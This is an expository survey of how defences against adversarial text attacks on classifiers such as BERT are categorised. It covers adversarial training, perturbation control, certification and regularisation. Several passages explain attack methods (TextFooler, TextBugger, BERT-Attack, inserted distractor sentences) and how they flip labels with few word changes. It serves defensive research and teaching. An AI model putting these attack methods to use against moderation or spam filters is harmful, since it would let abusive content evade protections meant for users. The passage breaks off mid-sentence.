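# Taxonomies of defences against adversarial text: adversarial training, perturbation control, certification and where they overlap

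## What an adversarial text is and what a defence can promise

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model err, although a human reader would still give the original answer. In language processing, the usual target is a text classifier, a model that assigns each text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, a topic for a news story, or toxic or harmless for a comment. Spam filters and moderation tools rely on such classifiers, so some people have reason to want them to fail. A defence is any change to the model, its training or its input that keeps the labels correct when an attacker alters the text. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni et al., 2022) sorts defences into adversarial training, perturbation control and certification. Understanding these categories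 requires knowing what an attacker may do to a text and what would show that a defence works.

### One review and its altered copy

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a one-sentence film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The paper's attack program changed three words, replacing "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully". The new sentence is slightly odd English but just as negative. A recurrent neural network classified the original as negative and the altered version as positive.

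A classifier of this kind first replaces each word, or fragment of a word, with an embedding, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers that represents the word inside the model. Further layers turn the sequence of embeddings into one score per label, and the classifier picks the label with the highest score. "Contrived" and "engineered" mean nearly the same thing in this review, but their embeddings differ, and three such differences were enough to change which label scored highest. Words with similar embeddings can also differ in meaning. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) points out that some embeddings place "worst" and "better" close together because the two words appear in similar grammatical contexts.

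Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, give the usual formal definition. Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ a text and $y$ its correct label. An altered text $x'$ is a valid adversarial example if

$$f(x') \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Sim}(x, x') \geq \varepsilon_{\min}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Sim}$ measures how similar the two texts are in meaning, and $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is the least similarity allowed. Usually a second neural network encodes both texts as vectors and compares their directions, which is an imperfect substitute for the human reader in the informal definition. Jin and colleagues list a failure in which their own method replaced "shows" with "testify" in a sentence about a man showing ransom money. They also asked people to label original and altered film reviews, and the labels agreed for 92% of them. Some of the remaining 8% is probably ordinary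 disagreement between readers, but some of the attack's successes may well have changed the correct label.

### What attackers change

Most attacks edit characters, substitute words or insert whole sentences. A character edit often works because the misspelt word is missing from the model's vocabulary, so the model gives it the same embedding as every other unknown word. Spelling checkers catch many of these edits. Word substitutions are much harder to notice because they leave the spelling intact and, if the attacker chooses well, the grammar too.

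Inserted sentences exploit a different weakness. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested models that answer questions about a paragraph. When asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, one model correctly answered John Elway. Jia and Liang then added a sentence about a Jeff Dean who wore number 37 in the made-up Champ Bowl XXXIV, and the model answered "Jeff Dean". Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score, which measures the overlap between the given and the correct answer, fell from 75% to 36%. People lost only 3.4 points when one such sentence, picked at random, was added to the end of the paragraph. Jia and Liang call the models' fault overstability, meaning that they were not sensitive enough to a change that mattered. The model that mislabelled the film review had the opposite fault. A defence that teaches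 a model to disregard small differences in wording is therefore no obvious help against inserted sentences, and might do harm. Most of the methods in this literature address substitutions and misspellings.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. A white-box attacker has its parameters and can compute which words most affect its output, while a black-box attacker can only submit texts and see the scores it returns.

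Three attacks recur in experiments on defences. TextFooler (Jin and colleagues) ranks the words in a text by how much deleting each one lowers the correct label's score, then replaces them with synonyms in that order until the predicted label changes. TextBugger changes each important word using the most damaging of five "bugs": an inserted space, a deleted letter, two swapped letters, a look-alike or neighbouring-key character ("fo0lish"), or a similar word. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) takes its substitutes from BERT, a language model trained to fill gaps in text, so that each substitute fits its context.

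These attacks greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy by changing few words. TextFooler cut a BERT classifier's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing about one word in six. On longer IMDB film reviews, BERT-Attack cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 90.9% to 11.4% by changing 4.4% of the words, which is nine or ten words in a review of average length. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same proportion of words in the short reviews but chose them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. The choice of words matters a good deal, so robustness to random noise is poor evidence of robustness to an attacker.

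### The perturbation set

To say that a model withstands substitutions, one has to say which substitutions. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, give each word $x_i$ of a text a synonym set $S(x,i)$, a list of permitted replacements that includes the word itself. The perturbation set is then every text that one can build by choosing one entry from each list:

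$$B(x) = \{\, x' : x'_i \in S(x,i) \text{ for every } i \,\}.$$

The number of variants is the product of the lengths of the lists. Ten words with five options each give $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ variants. The twelve-word review about contrived situations would have 244,140,625 with five options per word. Jia and colleagues, using their own rules for synonyms, report a median of $10^{31}$ variants and a maximum of $10^{271}$ for reviews in the IMDB collection.

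A defender can sometimes test every variant if the text is short and the attacker may change little. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) considered the review "you've seen them a million times" and allowed up to three typing errors, each a slip to one particular neighbouring key. That gives 2,951 variants, which a computer can test quickly. Under the same rule, the review with the most variants in the same collection of single-sentence reviews has 1,436,026.

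The perturbation set is the defender's assumption about what an attacker will change, and an attacker can make changes outside it. Jia and colleagues allowed each word at most eight neighbours, drawn from embeddings in which antonyms lie far apart. The attackers in the benchmark of Li, Xu and colleagues may try up to fifty substitutes per word, and most of those attackers use lists from other embeddings. A model that is safe against every combination of substitutes from the shorter lists can still fail against the longer ones.

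### Three regions to reason about

Discrete texts are hard to optimise over. A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the input would raise the model's error, but words change in whole steps, such as from "totally" to "fully". Many researchers therefore work in embedding space, where a word's vector can move in any direction, and define a continuous region around each word.

Suppose, for illustration, that embeddings had only two numbers, with "totally" at (0, 0), "fully" at (3, 0) and "utterly" at (0, 1). The discrete set consists of those three points. Their convex hull is the smallest region without dents that contains them all, here a triangle with an area of 1.5. In general the hull consists of all weighted averages of the synonyms' embeddings,

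$$\sum_j w_j\, v(s_j), \qquad w_j \geq 0, \quad \sum_j w_j = 1,$$

where $v(s_j)$ is the embedding of the $j$-th synonym. A norm ball ignores the synonyms and takes in every point within some distance $\epsilon$ of the original embedding. To reach "fully" the ball around "totally" needs a radius of 3, and its area is then about 28, nearly nineteen times that of the triangle. If "barely" happened to lie at (−2, 0), the ball would take it in as well. A ball of radius 1 leaves out "barely" but loses "fully". Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, make this case against the ball in general: it tends to miss real substitutes or to include far too much, and the surplus, they argue, gets in the way of learning. They prefer the hull. The argument is plausible but it doesn't settle the matter, since the best results in the benchmark of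 Li, Xu and colleagues came from a method that searches a ball.

Most points in a ball correspond to no text, because a vocabulary is finite and a ball contains infinitely many points. The vocabulary that Jia and colleagues used has 50,000 words, which makes only 50,000 points in a 300-dimensional space. The model can compute a score for the vector (0.7, −0.4) like any other, but no text produces that vector. The hull is smaller but also contains points that match no word, such as (1.5, 0), which is halfway between "totally" and "fully".

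The region determines what a proof implies about real texts. The hull contains every listed synonym, so a proof that the model is correct for every combination of points from the words' hulls also covers every text in the perturbation set. The proof can fail for a safe model, though, because the model may be wrong at (1.5, 0) but right on all the actual words. With a ball, a proof covers only the substitutes that fall inside it.

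### The robust objective

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters $\theta$ to make its average loss small, where the loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model gives the correct label less probability. Robust training aims at the average worst case instead:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\, y\big)\Big].$$

In the inner part, the attacker takes a text $x$ with label $y$, drawn from the data $D$, and looks for the variant on which the model's loss is highest. The defender chooses parameters in the outer part to make this worst loss small on average. For the example review, the model has to do well on whichever of the 244 million versions gives the highest loss, not just on the sentence as written. When the defender works with a hull or a ball, the maximum runs over vectors in that region and the rest of the formula stays the same.

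Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a long text. Adversarial training searches for a bad variant and may miss the worst one, so it tends to underestimate the maximum. Interval bound propagation calculates an upper bound on the loss, which is usually higher than the true maximum.

### Surviving an attack and having a certificate

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that a model classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share that it still classifies correctly after a particular attack has tried to change them. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which there is also a proof that no member of the perturbation set changes the prediction. The quantity one would really like to know is robust accuracy, the share of texts for which the model is right on every variant, and that is normally out of reach. The other measures enclose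 it:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\leq\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\leq\; \text{accuracy under attack},$$

provided that the attack and the certificate concern the same perturbation set.

A failed attack shows only that one search found nothing. TextFooler queried BERT an average of 166 times per short film review, which covers a tiny fraction of the review's possible variants. Huang and colleagues measured how much such a test can overstate robustness, using texts short enough to check exhaustively. They trained a classifier against HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to choose which characters to replace, and allowed three typing errors per text. The classifier's accuracy was 79.0% on clean text and 74.9% under HotFlip, but the exhaustive check found a robust accuracy of only 25.8%. A second model, trained with interval bound propagation, had a lower clean accuracy of 74.2% but scored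 73.1% under both HotFlip and the exhaustive check. One review, "you've seen them a million times", survived HotFlip, but the exhaustive check found that changing "seen" to "sern" turned the prediction from negative to positive.

Where exhaustive checks are impossible, the gap between the two bounds shows how much remains unknown. One of the IMDB classifiers that Jia and colleagues trained for certification scored 75.0% under attack and 74.2% certified, so its robust accuracy is known to within a point. This training lowered clean accuracy to 81%, compared with 89% for the same kind of network with ordinary training. Another of their classifiers, for which they only added random variants of the texts to the training data, scored 35.2% under attack and 0.3% certified. Its robust accuracy could be anywhere between those two figures, because a missing certificate may be due to a loose bound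 rather than a real weakness.

Researchers call a defence certified if it comes with such proofs and empirical if the only evidence for it is how it performed against particular attacks. A certificate is a stronger promise, but it holds for only one input and one perturbation set, so a proof about synonyms does not cover "sern". In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li and colleagues object that all but one of the certified methods they examined assume the defender knows the attacker's synonym sets, which a real attacker has no reason to disclose.

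## How surveys sort the defences

Reviews of attacks on text came before reviews of defences. Goyal and colleagues name four earlier surveys that cover attacks on language systems at length but defences only briefly, and aim to cover defences alone in their own. Their scheme has the three main categories and a fourth for the remaining methods. Other researchers sort many of the same methods by whether their robustness is proven, by the stage at which the defence acts, or by what the defender must know in advance, so a method can correctly carry several labels.

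### Adversarial training and its five subcategories

Goyal and colleagues define adversarial training as defending a model by adding adversarial examples to its training data. They subdivide it by how the examples, or the noise used in their place, are generated. It is the largest category, with about fifty entries in their summary tables, against twenty for perturbation control and fifteen for certification, although some works appear more than once.

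Data augmentation is the simplest subcategory. The defender alters texts, usually with an attack program, and adds the altered versions to the training set with their original labels. Some methods edit words or characters, while others append sentences, as Jia and Liang did with one about the "Champ Bowl", or use a second model to write new sentences. One such model paraphrases a sentence to fit a given grammatical structure.

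In adversarial training as a regularisation technique, there need not be any altered text at all. A regulariser is an extra term in the training loss that discourages some unwanted behaviour. Here the term is the model's error at the worst point near the original embedding:

$$L_{\mathrm{adv}}(x,\theta) = D\big[q(y\mid x),\; p(y\mid x+r_{\mathrm{adv}},\theta)\big], \qquad r_{\mathrm{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|r\|_2 \leq \epsilon} D\big[q(y\mid x),\; p(y\mid x+r,\theta)\big].$$

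In this formula, $q$ is the true distribution over labels, $p$ is the model's distribution, and $D$ measures how far apart they are. Training uses the given label in place of $q$. The vector $r$ shifts the embeddings by at most $\epsilon$. The formula is the inner maximum of the robust objective, with a norm ball as the region. Methods in this group approximate this maximum with a few gradient steps.

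Virtual adversarial training replaces the true label with the model's own prediction on the unaltered text. It finds the shift that changes this prediction most, in whatever direction, and trains the model to change less. For example, suppose a model gives a positive review a 0.8 probability of being positive, and the only two available shifts move that probability to 0.6 or 0.97. Ordinary adversarial training picks the shift to 0.6 because it raises the loss. Virtual adversarial training picks the shift to 0.97 because it is further from the original prediction by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions (about 0.23, against 0.09 for the shift to 0.6). Because the method does not need the label, the defender can also train on unlabelled text.

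The fourth subcategory uses generative adversarial networks, which train a generator and a discriminator against each other. The generator produces altered texts, and the discriminator learns to tell them from clean data or to classify them correctly. One of the five entries is instead designed to stop an attacker from recovering private information from the model's encoding of a text.

In the last subcategory, people supply or check the examples. One team that had designed an attack picked out 692 valid adversarial examples by hand for training. Another team asked crowd workers to find offensive messages that a classifier had passed as safe, retrained the classifier on them and repeated the process. Human checking keeps out substitutions that change the correct label, which would train the model on wrong labels.

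These subcategories can overlap. "Virtual" refers to the target that the perturbation moves away from, "human in the loop" to who made the example, and "regularisation" to where the perturbation enters training. Goyal and colleagues list one generator of textual-entailment examples under both data augmentation and generative adversarial networks, and the attack with the 692 examples under both data augmentation and human intervention.

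### Perturbation control

Goyal and colleagues add a second category because, they say, the methods in the first do not make perturbations interpretable or reconstruct the original input. Each of these two aims has become a subcategory.

Perturbation direction control aims to make perturbations interpretable. An unrestricted shift can end at a point that matches no word, so nobody can tell which change of wording the model has learned to resist. Methods in this subcategory restrict the shift, for example to directions that lead towards words in the vocabulary, and then train on the result. By this description, they are a restricted form of adversarial training. The survey's own listings support this, since one method, which uses word embeddings to predict a direction that preserves meaning, appears under data augmentation, virtual adversarial training and direction control. The subcategory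 has only three entries, and one of them compresses the embeddings in a malware detector, which narrows the space open to an attacker but has little to do with interpretable directions.

The aim of perturbation identification and correction is reconstruction. A detector flags an input as altered, and in some methods a second step restores it. Only seven of the seventeen entries in the table for this subcategory have a tick for correction, and not all seven repair the text. One of them, TREATED, compares the predictions of several reference models and blocks any input that looks adversarial. Blocking may be adequate for a spam filter, but a moderation tool that blocks every suspicious comment will also block honest users with unusual spelling.

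Goyal and colleagues are also unclear about when identification takes place. Their overview describes the strategy as "identifying malicious inputs during training" and correcting them. Under the subcategory itself, they say that the methods look for malicious inputs after an attack, but add that some only identify such inputs and filter the training data accordingly. Filtering the training data protects a model from planted examples, but it does not catch a review altered after training. Most of the methods they go on to describe, including the spelling correctors, examine the text that the classifier is about to label, so "after an attack" fits better.

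Goyal and colleagues call the whole category "perturbation detection" in their recommendations for future work. The name fits the detectors but not direction control, which does not detect perturbations.

### Certification and the remainder

The argument for putting certified methods in a separate category is that they cover the whole perturbation set. Goyal and colleagues argue that adversarial training can show the model only some of an attacker's possible variants. They object that perturbation control relies on perturbations already seen to recognise new ones and assumes a type of attack.

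The objection to adversarial training is sound, because a review can have $10^{31}$ variants. The objection that perturbation control presupposes a type of attack is weaker, because a certificate does too, since it holds only for a stated perturbation set. It also doesn't apply to direction control, whose methods don't have to recognise anything.

Goyal and colleagues divide certification into three groups. One group uses interval bound propagation, which passes lower and upper bounds through the network. Another covers recurrent networks, where bounds are harder to compute. A recurrent network reads a text word by word and passes a hidden state along, so the bounds must be carried through every step, and each step multiplies quantities that both vary. Methods in this group therefore use shapes other than plain intervals. Cert-RNN, for example, uses zonotopes, which record how variables move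 together. If $a$ lies between 0 and 1 and $b$ always equals $a$, then $a-b$ is 0, but separate intervals for $a$ and $b$ only show that $a-b$ lies between −1 and 1. Cert-RNN gives tighter bounds than POPQORN, an earlier method for recurrent networks, and runs at least nineteen times faster.

The third group, titled "other convex optimization based methods", contains some convex optimisation but also two other kinds of method. One is based on differential privacy and treats a sentence as a database and its words as the records. The other uses tree search to estimate the distance to the nearest harmful substitution. Randomised smoothing has no group of its own, and at least one smoothing method is in this one.

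One group is defined by a technique, interval bound propagation, and another by a type of model, the recurrent network, so a method can belong to both. ARC, for example, certifies recurrent networks and uses interval bound propagation for part of the calculation. The recurrent group contains two methods for transformers, the network type behind BERT, although transformers are not recurrent. The last group also includes a certificate against planted training examples, which are a different threat from altered inputs.

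The survey lists defences that fit none of its three categories as "miscellaneous". One removes bias from sentence representations. Another protects a commercial model from theft by blurring its output probabilities, because a thief who has copied the model can work out attacks on the copy. Two more look like adversarial training by the survey's own definition, so the boundary of this category isn't clear either. One is an attack that produces training examples of varying length, and the other is a variant of virtual adversarial training in which training accounts for how the attacker will respond.

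### Whether there is a proof, and four further attributes

In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li and colleagues first separate certified from empirical defences. They divide the empirical ones into adversarial data augmentation, adversarial training and region-based adversarial training. They use "adversarial training" only for training on embeddings shifted within a norm ball, while region-based training uses the convex hull of a word's synonyms. The certified defences are divided into interval bound propagation and randomised smoothing. The study has no group for detectors or spelling correctors because it concerns word substitutions, and its methods either change the training or take a vote among predictions.

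Li and colleagues use "adversarial training" much more narrowly than Goyal and colleagues, who use it for augmentation and for training on either region. A claim that adversarial training works, or fails, can therefore be true in one usage and false in the other.

Li and colleagues then mark four attributes for each of twelve methods:

- Norm-bounded perturbations: the method shifts embeddings within a ball of fixed size.
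- Synonyms-agnostic: the method works without a synonym list fixed in advance.
- Structure-free: the method works with any network architecture.
- Ensemble-based: the method needs several predictions, which it combines into one answer.

Their caption gives the second and third attributes the opposite sense, as reliance on synonym sets and restriction to particular architectures, but the text supports the reading given here.

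| Group | Methods | Norm-bounded | Synonyms-agnostic | Structure-free | Ensemble-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial data augmentation (empirical) | ADA, MixADA | no | no | yes | no |
| Adversarial training (empirical) | PGD-K, FreeLB, TA-VAT, InfoBERT | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Region-based adversarial training (empirical) | ASCC | no | no | yes | no |
| Region-based adversarial training (empirical) | DNE | no | no | yes | yes |
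| Interval bound propagation (certified) | one version for recurrent networks, one for transformers | no | no | no | no |
| Randomised smoothing (certified) | SAFER | no | no | yes | yes |
| Randomised smoothing (certified) | RanMASK | no | yes | yes | yes |

Interval bound propagation is the only approach that depends on the network's structure. It calculates the range of each layer's output from the range of the layer before, so the defender needs a rule for every operation in the network. Randomised smoothing is structure-free because it needs only the network's predictions on random variants of a text. It therefore works with any classifier, but it requires many predictions for each text.

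The attributes are useful because methods in different groups can share them. SAFER and DNE have identical entries because both combine predictions on variants that they build from synonyms. They differ in this scheme only in that SAFER comes with a proof. ASCC has the same entries as plain data augmentation, although ASCC searches a continuous region and augmentation adds finished texts. Only RanMASK, which hides random words, provides a certificate without relying on synonym lists.

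The attributes "norm-bounded" and "ensemble-based" describe how a method works, while "synonyms-agnostic" and "structure-free" concern what the defender must know or control. Someone choosing a defence for a real filter probably cares more about the second pair, because they won't know the attacker's synonym list.

### Where and when the defence acts

Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, take a broader view of robustness. For them a model trained on data from a distribution $D$ is robust if it performs well on data from a different distribution $D'$. The difference may come from an attacker or from ordinary life, such as a new dialect or a new kind of document. Their measure is the expected accuracy on $D'$:

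$$\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')\sim D'}\big[\,f(x')=y'\,\big].$$

The label $y'$ is the label of the new text and need not match that of any original. The definition therefore includes small edits that change the correct answer, for which a robust model should change its prediction. Most defences in this literature aim only to keep predictions the same.

The survey sorts remedies by "where and how the intervention is applied". Data-driven approaches change the training examples. Model and training-based approaches change the model or the way it learns, for instance through pre-training on more varied text or giving extra weight to examples that the model finds hard. Inductive-prior-based approaches start from an assumption about which features mislead the model. The designer may train a second model on only those features, then discourage the main model from relying on them. The abstract lists only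 these three groups, but the body of the survey adds causal intervention, which uses assumptions about what causes a label to discount features that are only correlated with it.

Wang, Wang and Yang divide adversarial training differently from Goyal and colleagues. They class both added texts and perturbed embeddings as data-driven, but put some adversarial regularisers under inductive priors. They have no category for certification, and none for detecting or correcting altered inputs at inference time.

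Asking where to intervene has some practical use, because the location of a fault can suggest where to fix it. Wang, Wang and Yang cite experiments by Liu and colleagues in which models were trained on a few difficult examples. This fixed some failures, which suggests that the original training data had a gap. Other failures persisted, which suggests a problem in the model itself that more examples of the same sort would not help much.

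Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, sort defences by stage of the pipeline. Pre-processing covers work on the data before training, and in-processing covers changes to training itself. Intra-processing happens while the model produces its answer, and includes cautious prompting and changes to how the model selects its next word. Post-processing checks or filters the finished output, sometimes with a second model as judge. Because they study large language models that write free text, the failures they consider include harmful or invented answers as well as wrong labels.

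Sorting defences by pipeline stage specifies when each one acts, which Goyal and colleagues leave open. Cleaning the training set is pre-processing. Kumar and Mishra give sanitising adversarial queries as an example of intra-processing, so a program that corrects the spelling of a submitted comment would presumably belong there too.

The same scheme counts adversarial data augmentation as pre-processing and adversarial training as in-processing. This split is clear when a defender prepares all the altered texts before training, but less clear when the texts depend on the current state of the model, as they do in many methods. A defender who generates new adversarial texts after every pass through the data is doing both augmentation and adversarial training. Kumar and Mishra define pre-processing as work that precedes training, yet they describe adversarial data augmentation as perturbing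 data to fool the model during training.

### Regularisation as a category of its own

Newer papers often give regularisation its own category. Goyal and colleagues use the word mainly for a loss term that contains an adversarial perturbation. In *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) keep the three older categories and add regularisation as a fourth, for loss terms that improve robustness without generated adversarial examples or a fixed synonym list.

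They also define the older categories somewhat more sharply. They call adversarial training explicit if it adds finished adversarial texts to the training data and implicit if it perturbs embeddings during training. Perturbation control either detects and corrects altered inputs or moves perturbations towards cleaner inputs. Certification builds a region around the input that is guaranteed to withstand perturbations. They also list a typical drawback of each: adversarial training takes a lot of computation, synonym-based control fails when the attacker's substitutes are unknown, and certification may take too long to verify.

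Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, discuss only adversarial training and regularisation. They take "synonyms-agnostic" and "structure-free" from Li and colleagues and turn them from descriptions into conditions of entry. Methods that build a convex hull from synonyms fail the first condition, so their benchmark leaves them out. What remains under regularisation consists largely of ways to curb a model's confidence:

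- Label smoothing changes the training target. With two labels and a smoothing value of 0.1, the correct label receives 0.95 instead of 1 and the wrong one 0.05 instead of 0.
- Flooding keeps the training loss near a chosen level and does not let it sink to zero.
- Temperature scaling divides the model's scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. If two labels have scores of 4 and 0, the model is 98% confident in the higher one. After division by 10 it is 60% confident.

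Accuracy under attack can be a misleading measure of such methods, a point Wang and Lin take from Raina and colleagues. If a model is extremely overconfident, the probabilities that guide a black-box attack hardly move, so the attacker has no direction in which to search. Raina and colleagues call the result an illusion of robustness and propose temperature scaling during training as a remedy. The problem extends to any method that alters a model's confidence, since this can change accuracy under attack by misleading the search, without making the model more robust.

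Two papers from the same year, both with Wang and Lin among their authors, differ on the value of the new category, regularisation. Wang and Lin call it a more attractive and effective alternative to adversarial training. Wang, Xiao and colleagues write that it needs less computation but tends to bring limited gains. Each paper also introduces a new method. Wang and Lin propose a form of temperature scaling, which belongs to regularisation. Wang, Xiao and colleagues propose PuRe, a module that changes the model's internal representation, and they set it apart from existing defences. The list of categories in such a paper serves partly to show where the new method stands.

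In *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026) name adversarial training, perturbation control and regularisation as categories of defence, but leave out certification. They also mention approaches that they don't assign to a category, including PuRe and methods that restrict or remove parts of a fine-tuned model.

They also define perturbation control as recognising and correcting perturbations during training, which again leaves the timing unclear. Their first example is a spelling-based defence by Alshemali and Kalita. Wang, Xiao and colleagues cite the same defence but say that it corrects inputs before classification. The two papers share three authors, so the difference is more likely loose wording than a disagreement about the method. Still, a reader who relied on the later definition would wrongly expect spelling correction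 to end with training.

### Which defences have survived attack, and one newer family

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's reference document on attacks against machine learning covers systems of every kind, including image recognition and malware detection. NIST (2025) identifies three classes of defence against altered inputs that "have proven to be resilient": adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. Formal verification uses logic solvers or calculated ranges to prove that a network's answer cannot change. Under Goyal and colleagues' scheme, randomised smoothing and formal verification would both count as certification.

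This list selects defences by how well they have withstood attack, which excludes detection. NIST reports that Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods and that Tramèr and colleagues later defeated thirteen defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. It also cites a result that detecting adversarial examples is as difficult as building a defence against them. If these findings carry over to text, they cast doubt on the half of perturbation control that relies on detection.

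Defences developed for images may apply only partly to text. The smoothing that NIST describes adds small random numbers to an input, which makes sense for pixels but not for words. NIST also notes that language is discrete and that attacks on it have to respect meaning. An attacker who misspells words has fewer ways to avoid notice than one who can change every pixel slightly. Text defences still need to be tested against adaptive attacks, because a detector's success against attacks not designed to evade it is weak evidence about attackers who know it is there.

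Newer techniques have also produced narrower groupings. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) covers attacks and defences that use diffusion, in which a model learns to restore data from noise. It lists three such defences for text classifiers: Text Adversarial Purification, DiffuseDef and MaskPure. Each adds noise to the embeddings or masks words, then has a model reconstruct the input, in the hope of removing the attacker's changes.

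These defences are closest to perturbation correction, but they can run the restoration on every input without first identifying which texts were altered. The survey found no published adaptive attack on any of them that works through the diffusion process, although researchers have made such attacks on a comparable defence for images. We can infer little about the strength of the text defences from the lack of published attacks.

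### The schemes side by side

The sorting questions below are in some cases the authors' own and in others follow from their definitions.

| Scheme | Categories | Sorting question |
|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | Adversarial training; perturbation control; certification; miscellaneous | Does the defender train on simulated attacks, find or restrict perturbations, or prove a region safe? |
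| Li and colleagues | Empirical (data augmentation, adversarial training, region-based training); certified (interval bound propagation, randomised smoothing) | Is there a proof of robustness? Four attributes then describe the method and its requirements. |
| Wang, Wang and Yang | Data-driven; model and training-based; inductive-prior-based; causal intervention | Where and how does the designer intervene? |
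| Kumar and Mishra | Pre-processing; in-processing; intra-processing; post-processing | At which stage of the pipeline does the method act? |
| Wang and Lin | Adversarial training; regularisation | Does training use perturbed inputs, or only a changed objective? |
| Wang, Xiao and colleagues | Adversarial training; perturbation control; certification; regularisation | As in Goyal and colleagues, with a separate place for loss terms that need no adversarial examples |
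| Abouzaid and colleagues | Adversarial training; perturbation control; regularisation; further approaches without a category | What does the defender change or correct during training? |
| NIST | Adversarial training; randomised smoothing; formal verification | Which classes of defence have proved resilient? |
| *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* | Diffusion-based defences, by the type of model they protect | Does the defence damage and restore the input, and for what kind of model? |

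## Adversarial training on word embeddings: FreeLB and ASCC

The simplest form of adversarial training is data augmentation, which means adding attacked texts to the training data. Dong and colleagues estimate that an IMDB review has $6^{108}$ variants on average, or about $10^{84}$, so adding ten altered copies of each review covers almost none of them. Picking the copies at random works badly because hard variants are rare. Under attack on IMDB, a classifier trained on random variants scored 46 points lower than one trained with ASCC, Dong and colleagues' method. The gap was only 7.8 points on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other. Dong and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to SNLI having fewer variants.

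An attack program finds harder variants than random changes do, but it is slow. TextFooler averages 166 queries for a short film review. At that rate, making one altered copy of each of 25,000 training texts takes over four million queries, and the copies go out of date as the model changes. Goyal and colleagues describe a proposal to save time by attacking only part of the training data, which reduces coverage further.

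Augmented texts also share the patterns of the attack that produced them. If the attack always adds its sentence to the end of a reading-comprehension paragraph, as Jia and Liang's does, a model trained on these texts may learn to ignore last sentences. A later method, AddSentDiverse, varies the sentence's position and uses a larger set of fake answers.

### One gradient step on the embeddings

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, perturbed the embeddings and left the words alone. Let $s$ be all the embeddings of a text joined into one long vector. The perturbation is

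$$r_{\mathrm{adv}} = -\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_s \log p(y \mid s; \hat\theta).$$

The gradient $g$ points in the direction that increases the log-probability of the correct label fastest, so the minus sign makes the step go in the opposite direction. The step always has length $\epsilon$. The hat on $\theta$ means that training treats the current parameters as constants while computing the step. The model then learns to classify both $s$ and $s + r_{\mathrm{adv}}$ correctly.

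Suppose that $s$ has two components, $g = (0.3, -0.4)$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$. The step is then $(-0.3, 0.4)$. To a first approximation, it lowers the log-probability by 0.25, so a probability of 0.90 falls to about 0.70. A step of the same length, $(0.4, 0.3)$, is perpendicular to the gradient and barely changes the log-probability.

Random noise is a poor substitute for adversarial perturbation because, in a space of many dimensions, a random direction is nearly always almost perpendicular to the gradient. The IMDB reviews in Miyato and colleagues' experiment averaged 239 words and each embedding had 256 numbers, which makes about 61,000 dimensions. A random step therefore typically has about 1/250 of the effect of an adversarial step of the same length. Every adversarial method they tried did better than every method based on random noise.

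A model could also make adversarial training ineffective by learning very large embeddings, so that a step of length $\epsilon$ has little effect. Miyato and colleagues prevent this by normalising the embeddings to a mean of zero and a variance of one, both weighted by word frequency.

The same paper applies virtual adversarial training to text, with the model's own prediction in place of the label. There is a small obstacle to computing the shift that changes this prediction most. At the original embeddings the two predictions are identical, so their divergence is zero, which is its minimum, and the gradient there is zero too. The method therefore moves a little way in a random direction $d$ and takes the gradient at that point:

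$$r_{\text{v-adv}} = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_{s+d}\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(\cdot \mid s; \hat\theta)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot \mid s+d; \hat\theta)\,\big].$$

The formula for virtual adversarial training uses no labels, so the method can train on the 50,000 unlabelled reviews in the IMDB collection as well as the 25,000 labelled ones. Ordinary adversarial training uses only the labelled reviews, and it eventually overfitted even the task of resisting perturbations. With the extra reviews, virtual adversarial training overfitted less and cut the error rate on clean test reviews from 7.39% to 5.91%, matching the best published result at the time.

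These are gains in clean accuracy. Miyato and colleagues offer their method only as a regulariser, "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary", because the perturbed embedding matches no word and an attacker presumably has no access to the embedding layer. Goyal and colleagues nevertheless list it twice among the defences, under adversarial training as regularisation and under virtual adversarial training. Both entries are fair, since Miyato and colleagues' paper contains both an adversarial loss and a virtual adversarial loss.

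### FreeLB: several steps and one update

A single step relies on the loss being roughly a straight slope between the original embeddings and the edge of the ball. When the slope bends, several shorter steps find a worse point. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method in image recognition, repeats

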